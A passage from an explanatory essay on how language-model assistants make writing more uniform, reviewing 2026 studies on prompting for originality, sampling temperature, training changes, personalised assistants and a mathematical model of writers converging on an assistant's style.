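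*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this. The original study treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested.

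They also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. The original description of two main groups was wrong, but mostly because the river was so much more common than the weaver. If two people each received one of these answers at random, both would get a river about 65% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other requests should produce fewer matches.

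Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and human writers might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that models had written most of them.

### Asking for something less typical

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five ways a user might ask the same 15 models to be more original. One request was to write as a poet known for startling images, and another was to work out what most models would say and then do something different. All five increased the variety of the answers on most measures. Among the answers that a labelling program could classify, the strongest requests reduced the share with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the program could classify fewer of the answers to those requests, and the number of different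 ideas didn't clearly rise. The requests also increased the variety within each model's answers more than the differences between models.

Wenger and Kenett told their models to be bold and original, and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between lists rose from 0.459 to 0.576, about two fifths of the way to the human figure. Telling the models to be bland and soulless also raised the distance, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from giving any unusual instruction.

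Another weakness of a general request for originality is that the model may give everyone the same second choice. If thousands of people ask for a metaphor without clichés, they may all get a pickpocket instead of a river. Instructions based on the writer's own habits should work better. The woman at the bus stop could tell the assistant to keep her contractions, name Albert Road and leave "my mum" unchanged. The models Van Nuenen tested changed stories about a third less when he asked them only to preserve the author's voice, without describing it.

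Another option is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest five, each with its probability. When they asked a model three separate times to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye", it always wrote about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. When they asked for a set of answers with probabilities, the stories featured a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

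| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain in variety came from asking for five. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested questions with many right answers and found that asking for probabilities did no better than asking for all the answers. The user's choice from the list also matters, because if everyone takes the most conventional of the five, their texts will be as alike as before.

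### More randomness

Models choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. In the two-phrase example, a temperature of 3 would undo an exponent of 3 and restore the original 60% and 40%.

Temperature works less well on real text, because a model applies it to each word or part of a word in turn. A high setting makes good but unusual words more likely, along with words that make no sense. Trott notes that raising the temperature makes text a little more novel and less coherent. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems and found that asking for five answers with probabilities balanced variety and quality better than changing the temperature alone.

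Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which admits unlikely words only when no word is a clear favourite. Even then, 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one method is weak evidence about the others, especially when that method is min-p. When they re-examined the human ratings that min-p's inventors had collected, they found no sign that min-p increased variety.

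Randomness has a more basic limitation for individual expression. It could make the daughter's letter differ from her neighbour's without making either sound more like its writer, and a measure of variance would still show an improvement.

### Changing the training

Developers have several ways to protect variety while they train a model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep good but rare answers in the training data, give unique answers more weight, or reward novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

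Further training on human text can also help. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming tasks, some models started out more varied than people and others less, and training moved both towards the human level. Mode collapse is therefore not permanent, at least on tasks like these.

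Survey answers and computer programs are easier targets than prose, though. A model that perfectly imitated the people who write to councils would also imitate their worst letters, and developers use preference tuning partly to prevent that. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models on individual novelists, which is closer to what a writer might want, but each model needed an author's complete works.

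### Assistants that know the writer

Most people haven't published novels, so a personal assistant has to learn from less writing. For *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people write difficult emails with existing tools. One complained that assistants always start with a line hoping the message finds the reader well. This person replaced the greeting every time, but the software never applied the change to later emails.

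PersonaMail asks about the relationship between sender and recipient, lets the user revise one part of an email at a time, and saves successful changes for later messages. In a test with 16 people, its drafts scored 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for a standard assistant. People also finished later tasks 42% faster when they could reuse saved changes. Because PersonaMail also asked about the relationship and situation, the higher quality scores don't show whether learning someone's style helps. The researchers also didn't measure whether different people's emails became less alike.

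Gwern (2025), in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, describes a more laborious method. A model reads a writer's work and extracts a style manual from it. The writer then asks the model to suggest edits, which usually make the text sound like ChatGPT, and presents them in reverse, with the model's wording as the mistake and the original as the correction. In the bus stop letter, "elderly residents" would be corrected to "my mum". Gwern finds this especially useful for fiction, but bases this on experience, not measurements.

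Personalisation addresses the individual writer's complaint more directly than randomness does. But an assistant that learns from a person's old emails may keep them writing as they did when they set it up. It may also learn from emails it has already influenced, and so reproduce its own habits as if they were the person's.

### Two assistants at once

People could also consult more than one model. In the writing experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, 247 people each wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one. Some worked alone. Others had one assistant, either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, which commented on their writing in 50 words or fewer. The rest had both, each with a different job. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments while the other dealt with logic and evidence.

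The average similarity between the main points of different people's essays was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Using one assistant therefore made ideas slightly but significantly more alike, while using two left them about as varied as in unaided writing. Essay scores improved by similar amounts with one or two assistants, but people with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

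The advantage of two assistants over one could still be due to chance (p = 0.065). The experiment also doesn't show that mixing companies helps, because the two assistants had specialised roles. Two copies of the same model with those roles might have done as well. Among the people with one assistant, some used GPT-5.2 and others used Claude, yet the group's ideas still converged. The study measured ideas, so the prose may have changed differently.

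### A theory of how variety disappears

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when people and assistants keep adapting to each other. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, explore this with equations. Each writer has a preferred style, described by how often they use certain features, and gradually settles at a point between that preference and the assistant's style:

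final style = (1 − c) × preferred style + c × assistant's style

Here c measures conformity, from 0 for someone who ignores the assistant to 1 for someone who copies it completely. The assistant has no goal in this theory. Its style either stays the same or becomes an average of its old style and what people write.

Suppose two writers both have a conformity of 0.5. One prefers contractions 80% of the time and the other 20%, while the assistant starts at 10%.

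| Assistant | First writer ends at | Second writer ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared, never changes | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Shared, learns equally from both writers | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Personal, learns two thirds from its user and one third from the average of both | 72.5% | 27.5% | 45 points |
| Personal, learns only from its user | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

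A shared assistant that learns from its users changes the style they converge on, but when everyone conforms equally, it doesn't change how far apart they end up. Personalising the assistant does change that distance. Variety disappears if everyone copies a shared assistant, or if people have no preferred style of their own. The theory assumes that these preferences never change. If years of reading model prose changed them, the real gaps would be smaller than those in the table.

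Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose how much to conform. Writers gain from being easy to read, which the theory equates with being close to the assistant's style, and from standing out from other writers. They lose by moving away from the style they prefer. Let L be the value of being easy to read, D the value of standing out and A the value of keeping one's own style. If L is greater than D, the best choice for each writer is

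c = (L − D) / (L − D + A)

and otherwise it is 0. With L = 3, D = 2 and A = 1, everyone chooses a conformity of 0.5. But a writer who conforms also makes it harder for the others to stand out, and doesn't take that loss into account. When all the writers value standing out equally, the best choice for the group counts D twice. Here 2D is 4, which is more than L, so everybody would be better off if nobody conformed at all. By choosing for themselves, they keep only a quarter of the variety, measured by squared distance.

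The result depends heavily on D. If nobody cares about standing out, as may be true of people who write tenancy guides, convergence makes everyone better off. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their equations only in simulations, so they can't say how much real writers value being different or how far those writers conform.

### One style or many

Trott contrasts the homogenisation hypothesis, in which language becomes more uniform and changes less, with the nova hypothesis, in which people develop private dialects. Trott later added a third possibility, that people will start to avoid whatever sounds like a language model's writing, such as the em dash.

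In the equations for personal assistants, writers at best keep the differences they started with, so the equations don't lead to the nova hypothesis. For writers to drift further apart, assistants would have to exaggerate their users' habits, perhaps by treating an occasional joke as a request for constant jokes. The equations also omit people who deliberately move away from the assistant's style, though the drop in the use of "delve" after it became a known sign of AI suggests that some do.

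Trott would bet on homogenisation over the next few years, because most people use one of a handful of models and few try to get varied language out of them. That lack of effort would matter less if assistants learned their users' habits automatically, for example by dropping a greeting that a user deletes every morning.
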